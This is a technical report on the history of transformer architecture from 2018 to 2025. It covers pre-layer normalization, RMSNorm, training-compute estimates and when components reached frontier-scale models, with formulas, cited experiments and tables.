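# How the transformer was changed part by part from 2018 to 2025

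## The 2017 transformer and the parts that were replaced

The transformer is a neural network design for sequences such as text. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need* as a better way to translate between languages. It was soon used for other tasks too. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call it the standard architecture for large language models, which write text by predicting it one small piece at a time.

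Between 2018 and 2025, developers replaced most of the transformer's parts, usually one at a time, but kept its overall structure. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) with two openly released models, DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025), and noted how similar their structures still are. He asked whether developers had made groundbreaking changes or were "simply polishing the same architectural foundations".

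How the transformer changed bears on whether to expect a sudden jump in AI, meaning a rapid rise in capability that would have taken years at the earlier rate. Such a jump seems less likely if models improve through replaceable parts, but only if the parts really are small and arrive at different times. Even then, the next part might not resemble the earlier ones. Architecture is also only one source of progress. *Transformer++*, an online catalogue of changes to the design, says that other changes since 2017 have mattered much more, including changes to training data, computing clusters and post-training (the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant).

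### From tokens to a prediction

The 2017 design consisted of an encoder, which read the sentence in the source language, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. Most language models since then have kept only the decoder. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this decoder-only form step by step.

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, which is a learned vector (a list of numbers). The 2017 base model used vectors of 512 numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a more recent model that uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

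From there on each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The term was already in use when Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how performance grows with size. Ferrando and colleagues take the fuller picture from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Leaving normalization aside for a moment, two additions describe what happens to the stream *x*:

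$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

A transformer model is mostly a stack of blocks, 32 of them in Gaperon. Each block consists of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and each layer's output is added to its input.

Attention is where information moves between tokens. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would help at this position, the key encodes what kind a position has to offer, and the value is the content that moves. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the formula is

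$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where *d* is the length of a key. In words: take one token's query and compare it with the key of every token so far, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. That gives one score per token. Divide the scores by √*d*. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The output is the average of the values under those weights.

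A mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. During training the model predicts all the tokens of a text in parallel, so without the mask it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The scores are divided by √*d* because they tend to grow with *d*, the length of the keys. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its slope is nearly zero and learning stalls. Their keys had 64 numbers, so they divided by 8.

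A single attention operation gives each token one weighted average, which mixes different kinds of relations between tokens. The transformer therefore runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own smaller matrices. A final matrix combines their outputs into a vector of the original width.

The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It widens the token's vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number, and narrows the vector again. Ferrando and colleagues describe one interpretation of this layer as a memory, in which each number in the widened vector responds to some pattern in the input and adds a stored vector to the residual stream in proportion to its response.

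After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into one score for every vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. No token attends to later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, and the system can store them. The model rereads this store, called the KV cache, for every new token. The cache becomes large, since a model of Gaperon's dimensions with the full attention of 2017 would keep 2 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, about 262,000, for each token of context.

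### The choices of 2017

That outline leaves a good deal open, and Vaswani and colleagues had to settle each point somehow.

Normalization was one of them. Layer normalization takes a vector *z*, subtracts its mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

Layer normalization is meant to keep training stable. The 2017 paper placed it after each addition, so every sublayer (attention or feed-forward) produced LayerNorm(*x* + Sublayer(*x*)) and the residual stream was normalized each time. In most later models, the stream is a plain running sum, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it, with a final normalization before the output matrix.

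Word order needed a device of its own. The attention formula contains no positions, and shuffling the earlier tokens would leave the weighted average unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a vector of sines and cosines that depends only on the position:

$$PE_{(pos,2i)} = \sin\left(pos/10000^{2i/d_{\text{model}}}\right), \quad PE_{(pos,2i+1)} = \cos\left(pos/10000^{2i/d_{\text{model}}}\right)$$

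Here *d*<sub>model</sub> is the width of the stream and *i* numbers the pairs of entries in it. The wavelengths range from about 6 to about 63,000 positions. For any fixed distance *k*, a linear function turns the vector for one position into the vector for the position *k* further on. The hope was that this would help the model attend by relative distance.

The feed-forward layer was four times as wide inside as the stream, 2,048 numbers against 512, and its nonlinear function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

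$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

Attention had eight heads of 64 numbers each, and every head had its own queries, keys and values. That arrangement is full multi-head attention.

"Attention Is All You Need" tested some of these choices on small translation models, scored by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A single head scored 0.9 points below the best setting, and 32 heads did slightly worse than eight. Learned position vectors scored 25.7 and sinusoids 25.8, a negligible difference. The final model used sinusoids because they might extend to texts longer than those in training. The comparisons did not vary the position of the normalization or the ReLU function. Developers later changed both, so at least some of the 2017 design appears to have been a sensible first attempt that had not been tested against alternatives.

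### Seven replacements

Developers can replace the transformer's parts one at a time because every sublayer takes in and returns vectors of the same width. Vaswani and colleagues imposed this constraint so that each sublayer's input could be added to its output. A developer can therefore use a different feed-forward layer and leave the attention layer alone. Here, a component is a part of the block, or the way of computing that part, that a developer can replace without changing the rest. Most replacements still require new weights, so developers usually introduce them with a new training run.

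| Later component | What it replaced in the 2017 design | Main problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-layer normalization | Normalization after each addition | Training stability |
| RMSNorm | Normalization that subtracts the mean as well as rescaling | Speed on the chip |
| Rotary embeddings (RoPE) | Sinusoids added to the embeddings | Quality for the compute |
| SwiGLU | The feed-forward layer with ReLU | Quality for the compute |
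| Grouped-query attention | Separate keys and values for every head | Memory when generating |
| Multi-head latent attention | Keys and values stored at full size | Memory when generating |
| FlashAttention | Writing out the full matrix of attention scores | Speed on the chip |

The right-hand column is simplified, since smaller stores of keys and values also make generation faster, and FlashAttention saves memory as well as time. Unlike the other changes, FlashAttention leaves the formula intact and changes only the order in which the chip does the work. The straightforward method writes out a score for every pair of tokens, or about 67 million scores per head for a text of 8,192 tokens.

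Some parts went through intermediate versions between the 2017 design and the one in the table. GPT-2 had already moved the normalization, and it used learned position vectors and replaced ReLU with a smoother function, GELU. Raschka lists what changed between GPT-2 and Llama, Meta's family of open models, and what stayed the same: the embeddings, the masked blocks, the residual additions, the output layer and the training task of predicting the next token.

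The choice of these seven is supported by *Transformer++*, which compares five open models of 2024 (LLaMA 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V2 and Hunyuan-Large). All five have RMSNorm, a gated feed-forward layer of the SwiGLU type and some form of rotary embedding. Four share keys and values in groups, while DeepSeek-V2 compresses them. The entries for FlashAttention and the placement of the normalization are less complete, with several question marks. The paper concludes that many of these changes do little for absolute performance but make a model much cheaper to run.

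### Training compute and the frontier

A component matters for the most capable models only if it works in the largest training runs. Researchers usually measure a run's size by its training compute, in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

Kaplan and colleagues give a short derivation of the standard estimate. To process one token, a model uses each of its *N* parameters (the learned numbers in its matrices) once, in a multiplication and an addition, which makes 2*N* FLOP. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how a change in each parameter would alter the error. That costs about twice as much again, or 4*N*. For *D* tokens of training text the total is therefore

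$$C \approx 6ND$$

Chinchilla, the DeepMind model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of those numbers by six gives an estimated training compute of about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The estimate ignores the work of comparing queries with keys, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that this work is small as long as the stream is much wider than a twelfth of the text length. For a stream of 4,096 numbers, it equals the rest of the computation at about 49,000 tokens, so the estimate is reliable for ordinary training but less so for training on very long documents. The estimate also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative feed-forward layers and send each token through only a few. For these models, *N* should count only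 the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, but Raschka puts the number active for any one token at 37 billion.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that performance depended strongly on scale and only weakly on shape. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 reached a loss (the prediction error that training reduces) within 3 percent of that of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. This makes compute a reasonable common measure for comparing components. A component's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the training compute a model needs to reach the same performance.

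In this report, a frontier-scale run is one that used at least about a tenth of the training compute of the largest publicly estimated run at the time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, uses a different definition in its database *Data on AI Models* (2025), which counts a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute at its release. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a record-setting run falls below a tenth of the largest run's compute in roughly 17 months. In September 2026, the largest run in Epoch AI's database was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold for a frontier-scale run was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, in March 2023. The larger of the two 2017 translation models used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about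 one twenty-millionth of Grok 4's compute.

These figures are less certain than they look. Developers often publish too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI works from what is available, such as the training hardware and the length of the run. It rates its best records as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 30. Errors this large can put a run on the wrong side of the line.

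### Three dates for every component

Three dates give the history of each component a common form:

- **Publication date:** when someone first publicly described the component.
- **First frontier use:** the date of the first documented frontier-scale run that used it.
- **Majority use:** the date from which most newly documented large language models used it.

The gap between the first two dates shows how long it took before someone risked an expensive training run on an idea, and the gap between the last two shows how long the rest of the field took to follow. Long gaps and small gains would fit the view that progress is gradual rather than sudden, whereas a component with a large compute-equivalent gain that reached the biggest models within months would count against that view.

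The second and third dates come only from published papers, and some laboratories do not publish the details of their blocks, including OpenAI for its recent GPT models. The first recorded frontier use is therefore the latest date at which the real first use could have happened. A laboratory may have adopted a component a year before anyone else wrote about it, in which case the recorded gap is longer than the real one. The date of majority use reflects only the models whose developers explain how they built them, which in recent years have mostly been open models.

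## Moving normalization before each layer (pre-layer normalization)

Moving the normalization is the smallest of the seven changes, since the block performs almost the same operations in a different order. Without its learned scale and shift, layer normalization (LN below) gives every vector of *d* numbers the length √*d*, whatever its original length.

Write *F* for a sublayer, either attention or feed-forward. The 2017 transformer normalized after the addition, which researchers now call post-norm:

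$$x' = \text{LN}(x + F(x))$$

Pre-layer normalization, or pre-norm, normalizes only what the sublayer reads:

$$x' = x + F(\text{LN}(x))$$

In pre-layer normalization, each sublayer takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input and adds its output to the unnormalized stream. The model normalizes the stream itself only once, just before the output matrix.

### A clear path for gradients

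Training moves each parameter in small steps in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient gives that direction and how steeply the error changes, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. To find the gradient for an early layer, the backward pass starts at the output and works back through every later layer, multiplying by each layer's derivative. A deep model multiplies many of these factors together, so little of the gradient reaches the early layers if most factors shrink it, and it can grow very large, or explode, if most enlarge it.

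For pre-norm, *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) writes the derivative of one layer as the identity matrix *I*, which leaves a vector unchanged, plus a term from the sublayer. Call the sublayer terms of two successive layers *A* and *B*. Then

$$(I + A)(I + B) = I + A + B + AB$$

and however many layers are multiplied in this way, the expansion still contains a bare *I*. So one part of the gradient at the end of the stream reaches every layer unaltered.

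With post-norm, each factor is *J*(*I* + *A*), where *J* is the derivative of the normalization, so every term in the product includes the *J*s. Layer normalization divides by the spread of its input, so *J* is small when the input vector is long. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) estimated this effect in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. In a newly initialized post-norm model, the vector entering the second normalization of each block has an average squared length of 1.5*d*, and the normalization therefore multiplies the gradient by about √(2/3), or 0.82. Repeating this over 12 blocks leaves 9 percent of the gradient, and over 48 blocks about 0.006 percent. This is a rough estimate of one factor in the product, and the paper presents it as preliminary.

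### The theory of 2020 and the warm-up

What Xiong and colleagues proved concerns the other end of the model, the last feed-forward layer. For a model with *L* blocks of width *d*, they bounded the gradient of that layer's second weight matrix at initialization:

$$\text{post-norm: } O\left(d\sqrt{\ln d}\right) \qquad \text{pre-norm: } O\left(d\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{L}}\right)$$

The *O* notation omits constant factors. The post-norm bound does not depend on depth, while the pre-norm bound halves each time the number of blocks quadruples. This difference comes from the final normalization in the pre-norm model. The expected squared length of the stream after *l* blocks lies between (1 + *l*/2)*d* and (1 + 3*l*/2)*d*, so the final normalization divides by a larger number in a deeper model, which makes the gradient smaller.

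These are upper bounds, and the proof uses a much simplified model in which attention has one head and starts out weighting all tokens equally. The measurements still agree with it. In translation models with 6 to 14 layers in both the encoder and the decoder, the gradient of that matrix stayed near 1.6 under post-norm at every size but fell under pre-norm as the models got deeper. Within a single model, the gradients grew towards the output under post-norm and were nearly level across layers under pre-norm.

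Xiong and colleagues used this to explain why transformers were usually trained with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises linearly from near zero to its maximum over the first *T* steps. If the gradients near the output start out large, a normal learning rate makes the first steps too big and training becomes unstable. Vaswani and colleagues had used a warm-up of 4,000 steps.

In experiments on about 153,000 German–English sentence pairs, a post-norm model scored around 34 BLEU with warm-up and 8.45 without it. With a short warm-up of 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at a maximum learning rate of 0.0005 but only 2.77 at 0.001. Pre-norm models reached around 34 without warm-up. They also learned faster, and after nine passes through the data they were nearly as good as the post-norm model after fifteen.

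The second test used the 12-layer version of BERT, Google's 2018 model for reading text. Post-norm BERT needed 10,000 warm-up steps and a maximum learning rate of 0.0001, and it diverged at 0.0003. Pre-norm BERT trained at 0.0003 from the first step. Pre-norm almost certainly reached a validation loss of about 1.69 after 500,000 updates, and post-norm after 700,000. The paper's text has the two names the other way round, but it then calls the result a 40 percent speed-up for pre-norm.

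*GradInit* (2021) stabilized the original post-norm transformer in another way, by choosing the initial weights more carefully so that it could train without warm-up. The 2020 theory is about the first training step, so it explains little of what happens later in a long run.

### In use before the theory

Pre-norm was about two years old by then. Xiong and colleagues point to earlier implementations in Tensor2Tensor and OpenNMT, two code libraries whose developers described them in 2018 papers. Among the papers considered here, the first to describe the change in words is *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, September 2018). Baevski and Auli built a 16-block language model at Facebook and normalized before each sublayer because "we find it leads to more effective training". Their paper, which is mainly about representing rare words with fewer parameters,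 doesn't explain the choice further. *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (2019) made the same choice and gave the same reason in nearly the same words.

At OpenAI, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) used pre-layer normalization in *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* because they wanted networks with hundreds of layers and found ordinary transformers hard to train at that depth. They borrowed the arrangement from a 2016 design for image recognition. They argued informally that every layer receives a gradient directly from the output, because the final stream is a sum of all the layers' outputs. They also scaled the initial weights by 1/√(2*N*) for *N* layers, so that the sum would not start out larger in deeper models.

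Baevski and Auli kept warm-up for 16,000 steps, and Child and colleagues kept it for 5,000 and found it important for stability. These early users therefore cannot have switched to pre-layer normalization to avoid warm-up, the benefit that Xiong and colleagues later stressed.

Raschka credits GPT-2 (2019) with making pre-norm popular. Xiong and colleagues list GPT-2 as a post-norm model, but this appears to be a mistake, since the GPT-2 and Sparse Transformers papers share three authors. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM later used pre-norm too, according to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026).

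Pre-layer normalization was therefore published in September 2018, or some months earlier if code counts. The first frontier model to use it was GPT-3 in May 2020, 20 months later. GPT-2 came out five months after Baevski and Auli's paper, but it was far smaller than GPT-3, and whether it was a frontier-scale run depends on which other systems from early 2019 it is compared with. Pre-layer normalization probably reached majority use sometime between 2020 and 2022, but this is harder to date. Raschka says that GPT and most later language models normalize before each layer, and *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) calls pre-norm the default in most of them, but neither gives a count by year.

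### Easier training, similar results

Pre-norm models are easier to train, but whether they end up better is much less clear. A 2019 study by Nguyen and Salazar, as described in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* also compared the two across more than 1,500 randomly chosen training configurations for models of 4 to 134 million parameters. Good configurations were rarer for post-norm, and its performance was harder to extrapolate to larger models.

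The difference in loss between pre-norm and post-norm can nearly disappear when the settings suit both. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) trained matched models and reported losses of 2.7603 for pre-norm and 2.7607 for post-norm. Adding the blocks in stages during training instead gave post-norm the lower loss, at 2.7330 compared with 2.7658 for pre-norm.

A single figure for pre-norm's compute-equivalent gain would mean little, because the gain depends on the post-norm model used for comparison. It may be close to zero if that model is well tuned and moderately deep, but it is very large if the model diverges. A laboratory about to spend months on one training run has good reason to care about divergence.

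### The cost of a growing stream

Pre-norm has a weakness that follows from its strength. The stream is a plain sum, and sums grow. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. Suppose each layer adds an independent random vector *h* of length 1. The cross terms average out to zero, so after *L* layers

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_1 + \dots + h_L \rVert^2\right] = L$$

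and the stream has a length of about √*L*. After 100 layers it is about 10, and the next layer's contribution of length 1 is a tenth of what is already there. To have a real say, that layer would have to learn to produce much larger outputs. This is the same growth that kept the gradients small in the analysis of 2020.

Sun and colleagues named the problem the curse of depth in 2025. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reproduced it by training pre-norm models of different depths at a fixed width. Deeper models had a larger variance in the residual stream at the last layer, and their layers contributed less by several measures. In the limit, a late block's output is almost identical to its input. The variance grew more slowly with some techniques that developers had adopted for other reasons, including mixture-of-experts layers and grouped-query attention.

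Sun and colleagues also proposed multiplying the normalized input of layer *l* by 1/√*l* as a remedy, so that layer 64, for example, receives its input at an eighth of the usual size. *IMU-1* (2026) adopted this scaling in a small language model. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tried it on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found that it did not improve their use of the later layers. If anything, it made the models rely more on the earlier ones.

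How much this matters at the depths people use is uncertain. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers and tuned the learning rate for every method at every depth. Post-norm diverged from 192 layers on, and the 1/√*l* scaling got worse beyond 96. Pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512. The paper's own method did better than all of these, as new methods usually do in the papers that propose them. DeepSeek V3 has 61 blocks by Raschka's count, far fewer than the 512 layers at which pre-norm got worse. However, some of a model's later layers could contribute little even at depths where adding layers still lowers the loss.

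### Normalizing in more places

Recent open models have tried other positions. The table gives the main ones.

| Arrangement | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | LN(*x* + *F*(*x*)) | The 2017 transformer, BERT |
| Pre-norm | *x* + *F*(LN(*x*)) | GPT-2, GPT-3, PaLM |
| Both sides | *x* + LN(*F*(LN(*x*))) | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 |
| Output only | *x* + LN(*F*(*x*)) | OLMo 2 |

The last three don't normalize the stream itself, so gradients still have a clear path. In the newer models, LN stands for RMSNorm, a variant that takes less computation. Normalizing a layer's output limits how much that layer can add at once. Raschka thinks Google's choice for its Gemma models is sensible, since an extra normalization adds little computation even if it turns out to be redundant.

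*Peri-LN* (2025) studied the two-sided version in models of 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, with five random seeds for each size. At the largest size, scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, ranged from 68.1 to 69.5 percent depending only on the seed. With a single run per design, researchers could easily mistake that variation for an effect of the design. In the *LayerRoPE* tests, the two-sided version got worse beyond 96 layers, a shallower depth than for plain pre-norm, so it does not obviously solve the depth problem either.

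OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes only each layer's output. Its developers reported steadier training, but the published comparison also included a second change, and Raschka notes that one cannot tell how much each change contributed.

Query-key normalization, or QK-norm, normalizes the queries and keys inside attention before the model takes their dot products. Without it, queries and keys can grow during training until some attention scores are huge and the softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token. Ignoring learned scales, QK-norm gives each query and key of *d* numbers a length of √*d*. Their dot product is then at most *d*, so the score after division by √*d* is at most √*d*, or about 11 for heads of 128 numbers.

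Raschka traces QK-norm to a 2023 paper on image models. It has since become common in language models, sometimes in modified form. MiniMax M2 uses a per-head variant, and Qwen3-Next uses one with a zero-centered scale. Cohere, however, left QK-norm out of Tiny Aya because it could interact badly with long contexts, one of the model's developers told Raschka.

### Changing the residual stream itself

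In all of these designs, every layer adds its output to a single stream with equal weight. By 2026 some developers were changing that too.

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, replace the one stream with several parallel ones, typically four. Stack them as the rows of a matrix *X*. The update becomes

$$X' = BX + C\,F(AX)$$

where *A* blends the four streams into one input of normal width for the sublayer, *C* distributes the sublayer's output over the four streams, and *B* mixes the streams with one another. All three are small, and the model learns them. The sublayer does no more arithmetic than before, yet the model can carry more information from layer to layer.

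In *mHC*, a paper from DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that learning *B* alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and learning all three parts lowered it by 0.027. But *B* is also the source of instability, because it replaces the identity matrix in the pre-norm derivative. Over many layers the signal passes through the product of all the *B*s, and nothing keeps that product near the identity. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the loss surged at around step 12,000, and the product amplified some signals up to 3,000 times. A gain of only 7 percent per layer compounds to a factor of more than 3,000 over 120 layers.

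To address this, DeepSeek restricted *B* to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one. Every new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the total across streams stays the same. The product of two such matrices is another of the same kind, so both properties hold at any depth. To enforce this restriction, the model makes all the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

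The remaining drawback is memory traffic. With four streams, plain hyper-connections read and write about 11 times as many numbers per layer as an ordinary residual addition. After considerable engineering, Xie and colleagues reduced the extra training time to 6.7 percent.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the restricted version of hyper-connections. Its larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. It also normalizes its queries and its compressed keys and values to stop attention scores from exploding. By the 6*ND* estimate, training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about a fifth of the 2026 threshold for frontier scale, so the model does not count as a first use of hyper-connections at that scale.

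The developers of Kimi, another family of large Chinese models, took a different route. They complained of "dilution", the shrinking share of any one layer in a growing sum, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts. Their Attention Residuals let each layer choose which earlier layers to read. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for the input to layer *l*:

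$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i$$

Here *v*<sub>0</sub> is the token's embedding and the other *v*<sub>i</sub> are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights α come from a softmax, as in ordinary attention, with one learned query per layer. Because they add up to one, the input no longer grows with depth. The model has to keep the earlier outputs in memory. A version that needs less memory sums the outputs within groups of layers and applies the weights to those sums. Each layer still normalizes its input before using it.

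## Cheaper normalization (RMSNorm)

Most recent language models no longer use the layer normalization of 2017, wherever in the block they normalize. They use a simpler operation called root mean square normalization, or RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it in October of that year. RMSNorm divides a vector *z* of *d* numbers by the square root of the average of their squares, then applies a learned scale γ:

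$$\text{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\text{RMS}(z)}\odot\gamma, \qquad \text{RMS}(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}$$

Unlike layer normalization, RMSNorm subtracts no mean and adds no learned shift.

This example leaves out the learned parameters. The vector (1, 2, 3, 6) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.87, so layer normalization turns it into about (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). Its root mean square is √12.5, or about 3.54, so RMSNorm turns it into about (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70). Both results have length 2, which is √*d* for a vector with *d* = 4 entries. The squared root mean square is always the variance plus the squared mean, here 3.5 + 9, so the two operations give the same result when the mean is zero.

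### Dropping the mean

Multiplying the vector by ten changes neither result. Adding ten to every entry also leaves the layer normalization result unchanged, but changes the RMSNorm result to (0.84, 0.91, 0.99, 1.22). Zhang and Sennrich hypothesized that layer normalization works because it cancels changes of scale, and that cancelling shifts contributes little. They argued that subtracting the mean does not reduce the variance of a network's internal values or of its gradients. Cancelling changes of scale has the useful side effect of making large weights change more slowly, as if the learning rate had fallen. If a layer's output goes through RMSNorm, doubling the layer's weights leaves the normalized output unchanged but halves the gradient for those weights.

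"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" tested RMSNorm by using it in place of layer normalization in several kinds of network, most of them designs older than the transformer. Many were recurrent networks, which process a text one token after another.

| Task and network | Running time saved | Quality: layer normalization, RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, transformer | 6.9% | 26.6, 26.8 BLEU |
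| Translation, recurrent (PyTorch) | 11.0% | 23.2, 22.9 BLEU |
| Translation, recurrent (TensorFlow) | 24.7% | 22.6, 22.4 BLEU |
| Translation, recurrent (Theano) | 34.0% | 22.3, 22.5 BLEU |
| Reading comprehension, recurrent | 15.1% | Similar error rates |
| Image classification, convolutional | 20.5% | 10.49%, 8.83% errors |
| Matching captions to images | 40.8% | 47.9%, 48.7% correct first choices |

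Quality hardly changed, except in image classification, where RMSNorm did better. The time saved varied far more, even between versions of one translation network written in different software libraries. The paper's abstract gives a range of 7 to 64 percent, but plain RMSNorm saved at most 41 percent. The 64 percent comes from a variant that estimates the root mean square from only a sixteenth of the entries. Transformers had the smallest saving in the table, since they perform fewer normalizations one after another than recurrent networks do.

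Some further tests supported the hypothesis. In a recurrent translation network, the internal values averaged −1.60 without normalization, −0.51 with layer normalization and −0.73 with RMSNorm. The mean thus stayed fairly close to zero with RMSNorm, even though RMSNorm does not subtract it. When Zhang and Sennrich started the weights off-center, layer normalization became very unstable and RMSNorm was more stable, although subtracting the mean might have been expected to help in that situation.

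Other researchers were simplifying layer normalization at about the same time. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) reported that removing both the learned scale and shift did no harm on six of eight datasets, and that these parameters increased the risk of overfitting. In *Transformers without Tears* (2019), Nguyen and Salazar proposed ScaleNorm, which learns one scale for the whole vector, whereas RMSNorm learns one for each entry. In their translation tests, ScaleNorm always matched or outperformed RMSNorm, so it is hard to argue that RMSNorm spread because it was the best simplification available.

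### Little arithmetic, much running time

Subtracting a mean takes very little arithmetic, but leaving it out could save 7 percent of a transformer's running time because a chip also spends time moving numbers to and from its memory. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, measured the time spent on this movement for one block of BERT-large during training, using PyTorch and an Nvidia V100 chip.

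| Type of operation | Share of arithmetic | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalizations, including softmax | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Operations on single numbers | 0.03% | 13.5% |

More than half of the 25.5 percent comes from the softmax in attention, not from layer normalization. Layer normalization alone takes 654 of 8,110 microseconds, counting both the forward and backward passes. That is about 8 percent of the time, though layer normalization does only roughly 0.05 percent of the arithmetic.

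In the same block, the first matrix multiplication of the feed-forward layer needs 34 billion arithmetic operations and took 451 microseconds, while a layer normalization needs about 29 million and took 63 microseconds. The multiplication did about 1,200 times as much arithmetic in seven times the time. It performs some 1,400 operations for every number it reads or writes, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. Layer normalization performs about seven operations for each number it normalizes, so the arithmetic units mostly wait for data. It also has to add up a whole vector before it can finish any entry. A straightforward program does this twice, for the mean and the variance, while RMSNorm needs only one such sum.

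Better programming can save some of this time without changing the formula. Ivanov and colleagues combined layer normalization with the three small operations before it, so that the chip no longer wrote out the intermediate results and read them back. This cut the time for all four from 172 to 101 microseconds. FlashAttention later applied the same principle to attention.

RMSNorm's advantage depends on how well the layer normalization it replaces was programmed. In Zhang and Sennrich's transformer test, 1,000 training steps took 248 seconds with layer normalization, 231 with RMSNorm and 210 with no normalization. The model without normalization failed to learn, but its speed is still a useful baseline. RMSNorm removed about 45 percent of the time that layer normalization added. If it removed the same share of the 8 percent in the BERT measurements, the total saving would be about 3.6 percent.

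RMSNorm's compute-equivalent gain is therefore close to 1 (no gain) when measured in FLOPs, because it removes almost no arithmetic and leaves quality about the same. The gain in chip time is roughly 1.04 to 1.07, according to these two estimates. That saving is worth having in a training run that costs millions of dollars, but it is too small to noticeably change what a model can do.

### From T5 to LLaMA

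Google used the same simplification in T5, a large model that treats every language task as turning one text into another. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5 in the same month that Zhang and Sennrich's paper appeared. Its journal version describes a layer normalization that only rescales and adds no bias, and for this it cites the original layer normalization paper but not Zhang and Sennrich, so the T5 team probably arrived at the idea independently. They trained a model of 11 billion parameters without testing the change separately, and left measuring its effect to future work.

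The first clearly frontier-scale run to use RMSNorm was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2021. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes it as GPT-2's design with two changes, RMSNorm and a different way of encoding positions. Its training compute was 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared with about 3.2 × 10²³ for GPT-3 by the 6*ND* estimate. Frontier use therefore began 26 months after RMSNorm was published. T5 arguably counts as an earlier case, since Raffel and colleagues scaled up both model and data beyond earlier work of its kind, and the gap would then be almost zero.

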